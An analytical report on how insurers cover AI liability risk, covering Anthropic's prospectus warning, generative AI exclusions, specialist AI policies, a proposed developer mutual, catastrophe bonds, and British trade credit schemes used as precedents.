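Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in October 2026 in the draft prospectus for its planned share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the warning that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that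 the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. It is better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it.

The largest developers can pay even big settlements without insurers. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the copyright settlement came to about 1% of that. OpenAI had roughly $60 billion in investor funds when the Financial Times wrote about its insurance, and was considering using some of it to cover claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is 200 times its reported cover, so OpenAI would lose little if insurers dropped it after a sector-wide failure.

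But developers have already promised much of this money to others. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anyone with a large claim against a developer would depend on its finances, which a sector-wide failure could also damage.

Smaller developers have less money and may have trouble finding cover. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Testudo, a specialist in AI liability, planned at its launch to turn away developers because technology errors and omissions policies, which pay for mistakes in technology services, already cover them. But Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* reports that some insurers now refuse to cover AI outputs under these policies. A small developer could therefore be refused cover in both markets.

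### What deployers can recover from developers

AI developers' standard terms limit how much a deployer can recover from them for losses caused by a faulty model. OpenAI's business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms, according to CSIS. Even large companies report accepting terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few developers to choose from.

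Suppose each of the 200 hospitals in the earlier example pays the developer $60,000 a year and owes one patient $900,000 because of the same flaw. Together they owe $180 million, but the caps in their contracts let them recover at most $12 million from the developer, leaving at least $168 million with the hospitals and their insurers. Without the caps, the developer could owe the full $180 million, which would use up more than half of a $300 million policy. Even with the caps, the patients could sue the developer directly, because they are usually not bound by a contract they never signed.

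Intellectual property is an exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against claims that the AI infringed someone's rights. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities. A court ruling against a widely used model could require its developer to compensate many customers at once, whereas a harmful medical error would usually fall under the 12-month cap.

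### Silent cover in ordinary policies

Most deployers have never bought AI insurance and rely instead on "silent" cover, which comes from ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. The law firm Jones Day (2026) argues that cyber or property insurance may pay for income lost when an AI logistics platform fails.

Insurers have mostly provided this protection without charging for it. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks, according to CSIS. Trout and colleagues add that silent cover scatters AI claims across many kinds of policy, so insurers cannot easily see where their exposure is building up or learn from their losses.

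No single policy protects a deployer against everything. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, published a table that compared 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance. CSIS counts 13 combinations where cover was available, nine where it was limited and 90 where policies excluded the risk. Many of the 90 exclusions are normal (a company does not expect its property policy to pay for discrimination claims, for example), although CSIS treats the table as showing where insurers have retreated. A company can insure each risk under a different policy, but the table shows some AI risks that no policy covered.

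### What the new exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) made generative AI exclusions available for general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and "advertising injury", such as defamation in an advertisement. Form CG 40 48 removes only the cover for advertising injury. Form CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

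ISO's definition of generative AI covers machine-learning systems that learn from data and can produce "content or responses". Trout and colleagues find this definition workable but note that it treats chatbots and agents alike, although agents can do much more damage. An insurer could therefore already use the existing forms to exclude agents built on language models.

It is less clear whether the definition covers other systems. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera that approves a whole production run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. An insurer could argue that each approval is a "response". The manufacturer could reply that the camera only classifies images and is not generative AI.

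A business could lose cover over a small use of AI. The ISO exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage warns that a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover if that estimate contributed to a later claim.

Some insurers have gone further and exclude claims over alleged as well as actual use of AI. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". The insurer W.R. Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies also applies to alleged use. Under such wording, a company might lose its cover because the person suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

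| Claim against a deployer | Policy that might pay | Exclusion that could prevent payment |
|---|---|---|
| AI-designed product injures a customer | General liability | CG 40 47 |
| AI-written advertisement defames a rival | General liability | CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 |
| AI gives a client wrong professional advice | Errors and omissions | Berkley's exclusion |
| AI hiring tool discriminates | Employment practices | Some insurers' absolute exclusions |
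| Directors mislead shareholders about the company's AI | Directors and officers | Berkley's exclusion |
| Hacker uses AI to steal customers' data | Cyber | Usually none so far |

According to Fenwick, cyber insurance remains the most stable source of cover, and some insurers have added wording to confirm that they cover AI-assisted attacks. Other policies can lose some or all of their AI cover without a visible AI exclusion. An insurer might narrow the definition of a professional service, or cap payments for AI losses at a small part of the policy's limit. The customer may discover the change only when it makes a claim.

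### Permission to exclude and actual use

Regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions by April 2026. An insurer can obtain approval and never use it, so this figure does not measure how many customers have lost cover. AIG, for example, has approval for an exclusion but no current plans to apply it, according to CSIS.

The most detailed figures come from Trades Coverage, which searched state insurance filings up to the end of July 2026. It found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were in force. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that there had been none in mid-2025. New filings peaked at 413 in February.

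The total counts filings rather than policies or insurers. If each form an insurer files in each state counts as one record, an insurer that files three forms in 40 states creates 120 records, and 34 such insurers could account for the total. But one filing can apply to every general liability policy an insurer sells in that state. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) may therefore be right about the number of policies, though a count of filings cannot confirm it. The count also leaves out most surplus-lines insurers, which do not have to file their forms in the same way and had started using AI exclusions before the ISO forms took effect.

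People in the industry disagree about how widely insurers have adopted the exclusions. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* describes insurers as moving from "discussing to implementing" them. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know in July how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Testudo's co-founder had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the forms immediately, but Testudo sells the cover that customers would then need.

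Insurers have reasons to hesitate before excluding AI broadly. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions could make a policy unattractive now that most businesses use AI. Some insurers may prefer to cover the risk for a higher premium. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

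The number of American lawsuits involving generative AI, however, rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to Testudo. Lam also argues that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse some customers altogether. A builder that loses only its AI cover is still insured if a wall collapses for a reason unrelated to AI.

Having an approved exclusion also lets an insurer act faster after a failure, even if it is not using the exclusion yet. Suppose an insurer learns of a shared flaw on 30 June, its policies expire evenly through the year, and it must give 60 days' notice of new terms, as in New York. With an exclusion already approved, it could remove AI cover from about 30% of its policies by mid-December. If it first needed four months to write an exclusion and get it approved, it would not have removed any by then.

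### Specialist AI policies

A few insurers now sell explicit cover for AI. Some add it to existing policies, as CFC did across seven product lines in June 2026, and others sell separate policies. According to CSIS, the limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much, and describe the policies as expensive, hard to get and often narrow.

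Testudo's policy was designed to fill the gaps left by general liability exclusions. It is a claims-made policy that covers five kinds of claim:

- financial loss caused by errors in AI outputs
- defamation and infringement of intellectual property
- bodily injury
- property damage
- accidental disclosure of protected information

Testudo's insurance is meant for companies that use another company's AI, for example in a customer service chatbot. At launch, it would not cover vendors that customise a developer's model to build their own AI product.

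Specialist insurers differ in how closely they examine a customer's AI. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout, maintains a standard for AI agents and requires certified companies to meet benchmarks in quarterly tests. Testudo promised customers it would not conduct invasive or time-consuming audits. This makes its policy easier to buy, but Testudo may learn less about the risks it insures.

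Some deployers cannot replace the cover they lose. Businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO introduced cyber exclusions for general liability policies, but Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policy for builders from insurers licensed in their state. Builders might find one in the surplus-lines market, where protections against cancellation are weaker.

### Why the limits are low

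The Geneva Association also assessed generative AI against nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. CSIS reports the result in two conflicting ways. In its list of key judgments, AI fails on the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses and information asymmetry (customers know more about their AI than insurers do). In its detailed discussion, CSIS lists the average size of a loss instead of the frequency of losses.

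Both versions include the maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, the two criteria that matter most in a sector-wide failure. The other two are less of an obstacle, because insurers could learn the frequency and average cost of ordinary AI errors from a few years of claims, provided that models did not change too quickly for old claims to be useful.

A risk that fails a criterion is harder to insure but not uninsurable, as the growth of cyber insurance shows. Customers seem to want AI cover. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries, and more than 90% saw a need for it. Over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to add generative AI to their policies.

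That extra 10% may not be enough. In the hypothetical portfolio with a shared shock, correlation alone raised the premium from about $10,900 to $49,600. The figures are not directly comparable, because a company would pay the extra 10% on its whole policy, not just on the AI part. Still, they suggest that many customers would pay for cover against ordinary AI errors but not for the capital an insurer needs to survive a shared shock.

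### Terms that matter in a sector-wide failure

The full wordings of the specialist policies do not seem to be public, except perhaps in part. The insurers' descriptions explain what kinds of claim they cover but leave open several questions about a sector-wide failure:

- Can the insurer cancel during the policy period, and how much notice must it give?
- Must the customer report a model update, and can the insurer change its terms afterwards?
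- Does the policy exclude failures that begin with the developer?
- Does one limit apply to losses that many customers suffer from the same cause?

Cancellation terms are especially important in policies from Testudo and Armilla, another specialist, because both sell on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London. In the United States, Lloyd's insurers mostly write surplus-lines policies, and in some states only the contract limits an insurer's right to cancel such a policy.

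A condition about model changes could have a similar effect to a credit limit. If a policy covered an agent only while it passed quarterly tests, the insurer could stop covering it within months of a model update without cancelling the policy. Customers would probably stop using an agent that failed, which would prevent some losses. But if many customers' agents used the same model, they could all fail in the same quarter.

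Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now, including outages, systemic defects and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They argue that insurers should eventually cover these losses separately, with their own pricing and perhaps their own pool of capital. Until then, the exclusion would protect insurers from the kind of shared failure that could lead them to withdraw.

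Such an exclusion could remove much of deployers' reason to buy AI insurance, since hallucinations are among the errors they most want to insure against. It would also be hard to apply. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong price, the model may have invented it, or the deployer may have given the model an old price list. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that it is often impossible to tell which without proper technical logs, so the insurer and the deployer may argue over the cause.

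Insurers and policyholders could also disagree about whether many claims count as one. Suppose the customs company from the earlier example has a policy that pays up to $5 million per claim and $25 million in total, with a deductible of $250,000 per claim. One flaw in its AI model leads to claims from 40 importers.

| How the policy treats the claims | Insurer pays if each importer claims $1 million | Insurer pays if each importer claims $200,000 |
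|---|---|---|
| As 40 separate claims | $25 million | $0 |
| As one claim | $5 million | $5 million |

If the claims are large, the company wants them counted separately so it can use the full $25 million. If they are small, it wants them counted as one, because each would otherwise fall below the deductible. The insurer wants the opposite in both cases.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. AI claims could be harder to group, since the same flaw can cause harm in many places over several months. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should define what counts as a single loss, for instance whether similar hallucinations caused by one bad dataset do.

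### Whether there is still cover to withdraw

The spread of exclusions gives a reason to doubt the comparison with 2008, when trade credit insurers withdrew existing cover. If insurers exclude AI before any large loss, they will have little cover left to withdraw when one comes.

This is largely true of the biggest developers, which already rely on their own money, and of deployers whose policies exclude AI, but not of deployers that still have silent cover or have bought specialist policies. Nobody knows how many companies are in each position, but the gap between approvals and known use suggests that much silent cover remains. Insurers could remove it at renewal after a failure, much as they added communicable disease exclusions after the pandemic began.

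An early exclusion at least gives a deployer that notices it time to look for other cover or use AI more cautiously before anything goes wrong. Many suppliers in 2008 learned that they had lost cover on a customer only when that customer was already in trouble.

But a company that misses the clause, or cannot find replacement cover, would be worse off than those suppliers. Trade credit insurers still covered goods shipped before they cut a limit, and they paid record claims in 2008 and 2009. A deployer whose policy already excludes AI would pay even the first AI claims itself.

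## Private arrangements that could keep cover in force

A company that has or can buy AI cover may be able to make that cover harder to lose. Trade credit insurance and other lines of insurance offer some tested ways to do this.

| Arrangement | Loss of cover it prevents | Who pays | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cancellable limit | A cut during the policy period | The insured, through a higher premium and a larger share of losses | The insurer can still leave at renewal |
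| Multi-year policy | Refusal to renew, or a new exclusion, for a few years | The insured, through its premium | One limit may have to last the whole term |
| Pre-agreed reporting period | Loss of claims-made cover for earlier mistakes | The insured, at a price fixed in advance | Earlier claims may have used up the limit |
| Captive | Refusal by outside insurers | The parent company | The parent may run out of money |
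| Mutual | Outside insurers leaving the market | The members | The members may be in trouble together |
| Catastrophe bond | Reinsurers failing to pay, or leaving during the bond's term | The insurer, and indirectly its customers | The bond may be too small, or expire |

### Credit limits that insurers cannot cancel

*Trade Credit Insurance: Operational Value and Contract Choice* (Yang, Bakshi and Chen, 2019) cites an estimate that insurers cancelled €75 billion of credit limits in the first few months of 2009. Many customers then left. *Trade credit insurance: Taking some skin in the game* (Yates) reports that the number of British policies fell from 14,086 in 2008 to 10,550 in 2012, though mergers and insolvencies explain some of the fall.

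Some insurers saw an opportunity in promising not to cancel cover. According to Treasury & Risk's *Buyers market in export trade credit insurance* (2013), more than a dozen entered the export market with non-cancellable limits, and Euler Hermes, Atradius and Coface began offering them too.

A non-cancellable limit stays in place for a fixed period, often 12 months, but it does not cover every sale in that period. *Understanding Cancelable vs. Non-Cancelable Limits under Trade Credit Insurance Policies* (Aitken, 2013) explains that most policies stop covering new sales to a buyer that is going bankrupt, is in grave financial difficulty or is too many days late in paying. The trade body ICISA stresses that the policy's terms set when this happens and the insurer has no discretion.

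In 2008, such limits would have helped a sound retailer by preventing insurers from withdrawing cover on it just because other retailers were failing. Woolworths' suppliers might have gained only a few more weeks or months of cover, until the chain paid late or its difficulties became serious enough to meet the policy's conditions for withdrawal.

The ESRB expects non-cancellable cover to cost more, because insurers must charge in good years for the risk of being unable to withdraw in a bad one. Policyholders also usually bear a larger share of their losses. Many of these policies are written on an excess-of-loss basis, under which the supplier absorbs its ordinary bad debts and the insurer pays only for losses above an agreed amount.

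Yang and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why the supplier has to share the losses. As a simplified example, suppose a supplier can ship goods to a buyer for £100,000 on credit or sell them elsewhere for £60,000, and its insurer pays 90% of any loss.

| | Buyer has a 20% chance of failing | Buyer has a 60% chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment from the buyer | £80,000 | £40,000 |
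| Price elsewhere | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Better choice for supplier and insurer together | Ship | Sell elsewhere |
| Insurer's expected payout if the supplier ships | £18,000 | £54,000 |
| What the insurer prefers, if it can cancel | Cancel | Cancel |
| What the supplier prefers, if the insurer cannot cancel | Ship | Ship |

Once the insurer has its premium, it gains nothing from the sale, so it may cancel even when the supplier ought to ship. If cover is guaranteed, the supplier may ship to a buyer that will probably fail, because the insurer bears most of the loss. In this example, the supplier can expect £94,000 from doing so, and only a deductible of more than about £67,000 would make it sell elsewhere. A deductible that large would leave it with little insurance.

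Yang and colleagues find that non-cancellable cover works best when the supplier has poor alternatives, as in a recession, and the insurer can monitor buyers cheaply.

### How non-cancellable cover fared in 2020

The pandemic brought the first global recession after non-cancellable trade credit policies had spread. In Moorcraft's *How has COVID-19 impacted trade credit insurance?*, James Musters, who ran Euler Hermes' non-cancellable business in the Americas, reports much lower claims than on ordinary trade credit policies. He also says his customers saw little change in how the insurer treated them.

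Musters credits careful selection for the good results. Euler Hermes offered non-cancellable cover only to the strongest companies in each sector, and they paid the first part of every loss themselves. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if insurers made the same promise to weaker companies. ICISA warns that many small businesses could not get such cover because they lack the necessary credit management.

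Ordinary policies held up fairly well too. In *Are Trade Credit insurers still open for business?*, Talboys (2021), a broker at Willis Towers Watson, reported seeing no wide-scale cancellations. Some ordinary policies had a clause that delayed the effect of a cut, a weaker protection than a non-cancellable limit. Most of the broker's clients renewed with premium increases of 5% to 15%.

Government support makes 2020 a weak test of both kinds of policy. Talboys had expected a large rise in claims, but it had not arrived by May 2021, perhaps because public money was keeping companies alive. AIG and Markel, two of the insurers that had promoted non-cancellable cover, also took part in the British government's *Trade Credit Reinsurance Scheme* (2020). Insurers kept their promise in 2020 without facing a long run of heavy losses.

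For AI liability, a promise not to cancel would add less than it did for trade credit, because contracts and state laws already often restrict cancellation. It would mainly help surplus-lines customers whose contracts allow cancellation at a few days' notice.

An AI insurer would also find it harder to write the automatic conditions. Both sides can check whether an invoice is overdue, but if cover stopped when a deployer kept using a model it knew to be flawed, the insurer and the deployer could argue for years about what the deployer had known.

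### Longer policies and agreed reporting periods

An insurer can still decline to renew a non-cancellable policy, and this is mostly how liability insurers withdraw cover. Multi-year policies delay renewal. If an insurer decided to leave the market, half of its annual policies would end within six months, but only a sixth of its three-year policies would.

Insurers already sell banks and commodity traders long policies against borrowers' defaults. Global Trade Review's *Industry players call for a harmonised view of credit insurance during Covid 19* (2020) describes this cover as non-cancellable and longer than ordinary trade credit insurance, with more than 60 insurers offering it. Banks use it partly to reduce the capital they must hold, so they need reliable cover. Reed Smith's *Covid 19 making the most of your insurance cover credit risk* (2020) advised customers renewing that year to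 check for new exclusions and warned that cover for aviation and hospitality might be scarce, but customers in the middle of a long policy could wait to renew.

A longer policy would have helped the customs company in the earlier example. If the company gave no notice of circumstances and the claims were unrelated, it had to pay $40 million of its $43 million of claims itself. Under a three-year claims-made policy starting in January 2027, the 2028 claims would have arrived in the same policy period, which would have begun before the company knew about the flaw.

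| Three-year policy | Insurer pays | Company pays |
|---|---|---|
| One $25 million limit for all three years | $25m | $18m |
| A new $25 million limit each year, claims unrelated | $28m | $15m |
| A new $25 million limit each year, claims related | $25m | $18m |

The cheaper version has a single limit, so if the company used up the $25 million in 2028, it would have no cover left for an unrelated mistake in 2029.

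Insurers have good reason to be wary of long AI policies. A three-year policy sold in January 2027 would cover models that nobody had built yet, and the insurer would probably have to renew its own reinsurance every year. The insurer might agree to such a policy only if it could change the terms after a model update, which would restore much of its freedom to withdraw cover.

A company that cannot get a long policy could agree the terms of an extended reporting period when it first buys cover, so that both sides fix the price before anything goes wrong. To avoid Segal's problem, the contract should let the company buy the extended reporting period even if the insurer offers to renew on much worse terms. The reporting period would still not cover mistakes the company makes after the policy ends.

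### Captives

A large company can also set up its own insurer, called a captive. A pure captive insures only its parent, so it is unlikely to add an exclusion or refuse to renew against the parent's wishes. Trout expects the largest AI companies to use captives if a law requires them to have insurance but lets them choose the insurer.

A pure captive doesn't spread risk outside the group, because its parent provides the money. If a developer moves $1 billion into a captive, the group still has $1 billion to pay claims. Setting the money aside stops the parent from spending it on computing power, unless the captive is allowed to lend it back.

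A captive can bring in outside money by buying reinsurance, and many companies set one up partly to deal with reinsurers directly. But the reinsurer can withdraw at renewal, just as an ordinary insurer can. The captive can then still cover its parent, but only with the parent's own money.

### A mutual for frontier developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. It has no outside shareholders to pay, so it can charge less and return any surplus to its members. It also has little reason to leave the market while its members still need cover, though it may have to cut any cover that depends on outside reinsurers, as the shipowners' clubs did in the Persian Gulf.

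In December 2025 Trout proposed a mutual for the few developers of the most advanced AI models, following the example of American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners realised that one operator's mistake could turn the public against all of them. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the industry's mutual now insures only the institute's members and uses the inspections to set premiums. An ordinary insurer had already covered the plants' liability before the accident, and Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals are better at making an industry police itself.

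Trout doubts that AI developers would form a mutual unprompted and therefore wants a law with three main requirements:

- The developers must insure against specific catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure and chemical, biological or nuclear harm.
- Each developer needs a limit of about $2 billion or more.
- The insurer must have a high financial rating, and a pure captive does not qualify.

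After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer cover of a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. The market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. AI developers would then have a strong reason to form a mutual insurer. If they could not agree on one, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint association, which would charge more.

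Trout's employer sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the article. A law requiring insurance could help such companies, but a mutual owned by the developers would not obviously help them.

The best argument for the proposed mutual is that it could help prevent a disaster. With billions at stake, it could not wait to learn about the risk from claims, so it would have to study its members' models in advance. It could also borrow engineers from the developers, who have most of the relevant expertise. The proposal is less convincing as a way to pay for a disaster, because a handful of members cannot spread much risk.

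### Five developers and a $10 billion loss

If five developers each paid $200 million a year into a mutual, the fund would hold $3 billion after three years, assuming no claims or investment returns. Each annual payment would be 10% of a $2 billion limit, and 10% is the top of the price range Trout heard from insurers.

If the mutual then has to pay a $10 billion loss, it is $7 billion short. It could ask its members for the rest, but each member's share depends on how many of them can still pay.

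| Members able to pay | Extra payment from each | Equivalent in yearly contributions |
|---|---|---|
| All five | $1.4bn | 7 years |
| Four, if the developer that caused the loss cannot pay | $1.75bn | Almost 9 years |
| Two, if two other developers are also in trouble | $3.5bn | 17.5 years |
| None | Nothing | The fund covers only 30% of the loss |

The richest developers could afford this today. An extra $1.4 billion would be about 1% of the money Anthropic has on hand. But an AI disaster could hurt developers that had done nothing wrong. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. If governments reacted similarly to an AI disaster, every member could lose revenue just as the mutual asked for more money.

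Waiting for a larger fund is also risky. The mutual would need ten years of contributions to hold $10 billion. If each developer independently had a 1% chance per year of causing a loss that large, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one such loss before the fund was full.

If a single developer caused a $10 billion disaster, the mutual would owe only the $2 billion limit, which the $3 billion fund could pay in full. The developer or its victims would bear the other $8 billion. The mutual would owe $10 billion only if all five members used up their limits together, perhaps because one method of attack worked on all their models.

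In that case, each developer would already have paid in $600 million and would owe another $1.4 billion, so it would pay $2 billion in total and receive $2 billion of cover. The mutual would have helped the developers set some money aside, but it would not have moved any of the loss to anyone else.

After a large loss, the members might also vote to reduce their own cover, through lower limits or new exclusions, to avoid paying for a rival's next mistake. A law like the one Trout proposes could forbid this, but a voluntary mutual would have no such protection.

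### Catastrophe bonds

To cover losses that hit all its members, the mutual would need money from outside the industry. Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds as one source for extreme AI risks. Investors buy the bonds, and a separate company holds their money in safe assets, usually for about three years. The investors earn interest plus a premium from the insurer that arranged the bonds. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer receives some or all of the money, and otherwise the investors get it back.

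Catastrophe bonds remove two of the dangers of ordinary reinsurance. Investors cannot withdraw their money once losses begin, and the insurer need not worry that they will be unable to pay. Alphabet, Google's parent company, used catastrophe bonds for earthquake cover in 2020, so at least one large AI developer is already familiar with them.

Cyber insurance shows that investors will also take on a technology risk. In January 2023 the insurer Beazley arranged a $45 million bond that would help pay its claims if a single cyber event cost it more than $300 million. Late that year, four insurers and reinsurers raised about $415 million in total through larger cyber bonds. This was progress for a new market, but $415 million would fill only 6% of the mutual's $7 billion gap.

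Filling the whole gap would be expensive. If investors wanted a premium of 10% a year, $7 billion of bonds would cost the mutual $700 million a year, out of contributions of $1 billion. Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. An AI disaster could bring down the share prices of many technology companies, so investors might want a higher premium for AI bonds.

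The insurer and investors also need to agree on what triggers payment. They could easily measure whether a widely used model had been offline for 48 hours, but an outage may cause few liability claims. A bond that paid according to the insurer's claims would match its losses better. Those claims can take years to settle, however, and a three-year bond might mature before anyone knew the total. The contract would have to let the insurer keep the money longer, which investors would dislike.

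Even a bond that works as intended protects the insurer rather than its customers. An ordinary insurer could collect the money, pay its existing claims and still exclude AI from every policy at the next renewal. It would be more likely to keep selling cover if it could replace the bond at a reasonable price. The CrowdStrike outage did not trigger the cyber bonds, so it is still unknown what investors would charge for new ones after losing their money.

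## Government backing for cover

A mutual or a catastrophe bond can run out of money in a large enough disaster. A government can promise far more, and in return it can ask insurers to keep selling cover. Britain has intervened in trade credit insurance twice, with a 2009 scheme that supported about £19 million of cover and a 2020 scheme that supported about £120 billion.

### Topping up reduced limits in 2009

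The National Audit Office's *Support to business during a recession* (2010) describes the first scheme, which opened on 1 May 2009 with up to £5 billion of government support, nearly a year after insurers began cutting cover for Woolworths' suppliers. If an insurer had reduced its limit on a buyer, the supplier could buy extra cover from the government for six months, at first up to £1 million per buyer. The extra cover could not exceed what the insurer still provided, so a supplier whose insurer had withdrawn entirely could buy none.

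For a buyer whose original limit was £100,000, the rule worked like this:

| Limit after the insurer's cut | Largest top-up | Total cover |
|---|---|---|
| £70,000 | £30,000 | £100,000 |
| £40,000 | £40,000 | £80,000 |
| £10,000 | £10,000 | £20,000 |
| £0 | £0 | £0 |

The scheme deliberately gave suppliers the least help with the buyers that insurers trusted least. Peter Mandelson, the business secretary, told Insurance Times (2009) that the government would not "prop up bad businesses". Fabrice Desnos of Euler Hermes saw the scheme as an endorsement of insurers' decisions about which risks to drop.

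The insurer also bore the first loss. If the buyer in the second row failed owing £60,000, the insurer would pay £40,000 and the government £20,000, ignoring the supplier's own share. This stopped insurers from passing their worst risks to the taxpayer. But it also gave them a reason to withdraw, because a supplier with a top-up could ship more and so was more likely to use up the insurer's part of the cover. Of the 109 top-up policies sold, 20 ended early because the insurer had withdrawn its remaining cover.

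The scheme was expensive at first. Insurance Times put the cost at about 4.6% of the goods insured, compared with 1.6% for a French scheme that had opened in November 2008. The National Audit Office gives a premium of 2%, perhaps because it leaves out the insurer's charge. In August the government halved the premium to 1% and doubled the maximum top-up to £2 million. By then only 52 companies had bought cover, worth £1.1 million in total, according to CMS's *Further changes to Government credit insurance top-up scheme* (2009).

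Accountancy Age's *£5bn government trade credit scheme is branded a failure* (2009) reported that 72 suppliers had bought £18 million of cover by December. The amount had risen sixteenfold since August, but the number of suppliers had risen by only 20, so the better terms seem to have helped mainly suppliers that already qualified. The final total was £18.6 million, less than 0.4% of the £5 billion on offer, and the government paid a single claim of £81,000.

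The business department said this was because many companies had found other ways to adapt. Edward Rimmer of Bibby Financial Services, which lends to businesses against their unpaid invoices, blamed the exclusion of suppliers that had lost all their cover. Both probably contributed. Desnos had expected low demand, but the scheme fell far short of making a difference to a thousand small and medium-sized businesses, which he had said would make it a success.

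### Reinsuring most of the market in 2020

The government considered reinsuring trade credit insurers in 2009 but rejected the idea, then adopted it in 2020. According to the official evaluation, *Evaluation of the Trade Credit Reinsurance (TCR) scheme* (Meiske, Johnson and colleagues, 2023), insurers warned in March 2020 that the pandemic threatened the market. They had already started to cut limits, and one forecast predicted that 30% to 55% of British cover would disappear. The government announced its plan in May, and insurers informally agreed to keep cover in place while the two sides negotiated. Nine insurers with about 85% of the market signed contracts in September, backdated to April.

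Suppliers did not have to apply, and only 39% of those surveyed knew the scheme existed. When a buyer failed to pay, the insurer settled the claim as usual and the government reimbursed 90% of it. If insurers' total losses passed £3 billion, the government would pay all of the next £7 billion.

In return, insurers promised not to cut limits because of Covid-19 and to keep their normal underwriting standards. They also had to give up profits on the guaranteed business, along with the related dividends and senior bonuses, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020). Until December 2020 the government took all the premiums and repaid insurers' running costs. When it extended the scheme to June 2021, it let insurers keep 10% of premiums and made them bear 10% of every claim, however large the total.

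Cover stayed steady, with the participating insurers' combined limits remaining between £118 billion and £128 billion. However, 30% of surveyed policyholders said they had lost all cover on more of their customers than in normal times. The evaluators gave more weight to insurers' records because people find it hard to judge such changes in a telephone survey.

By March 2022 the scheme had paid £44 million on 7,639 claims, and the government had a surplus of £212.6 million after administrative costs. Some claims could still arrive, but the evaluators expected the scheme to finish in surplus. The surplus came from premiums that suppliers had paid and insurers had passed on to the government, so the result was good for taxpayers but poor for insurers. Many insurers told the evaluators that they would not have agreed to the extension if they had known how much other support businesses would get.

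### What would have happened without the scheme

Insurers estimated in interviews that without the scheme they would have withdrawn between 7% and 35% of their cover. The 7% estimate came from an insurer that allowed for the government's other pandemic support. In the insurers' monthly reports, actual limits were only 8% to 11% higher than the limits they said they would have set without the scheme, but half of the insurers had simply reported the same figure for both. Excluding those insurers raises the difference to between 31% and 50%.

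The evaluators found no suitable comparison group. Businesses without trade credit insurance were too different. Insurers outside the scheme had mostly stayed out because their policies did not qualify, and they may have kept cover anyway to avoid losing customers to rivals. An American study provides a limited comparison. It estimated that insurers there, who had no such scheme, cut cover by 13.8%, although part of any fall in cover might reflect suppliers trading less.

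Meiske and colleagues built a model that assumed that, without government backing, insurers would have withdrawn 30% of cover until June 2020 and 10% after that. About £55.5 billion of sales would have lost insurance. Suppliers would have stopped only £6.1 billion of those sales, and competitors would have made more than half of the stopped sales instead. After adding the effect on the suppliers' own suppliers, they estimated that the backing benefited the economy by £2.5 billion. This estimate leaves out any businesses that would have failed.

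Insurance Age's *Government closes £10bn trade credit scheme and announces market review* quotes a joint statement by the government and the insurers' association that the scheme had protected more than £575 billion of turnover. The evaluators' model starts from a lower figure, £383 billion.

### Why the second scheme reached more suppliers

| | Top-up scheme, 2009 | Reinsurance scheme, 2020–21 |
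|---|---|---|
| Timing | After insurers had cut limits | Before most of the feared cuts |
| How suppliers got cover | Applied and paid extra for each buyer | Automatically, through their existing policy |
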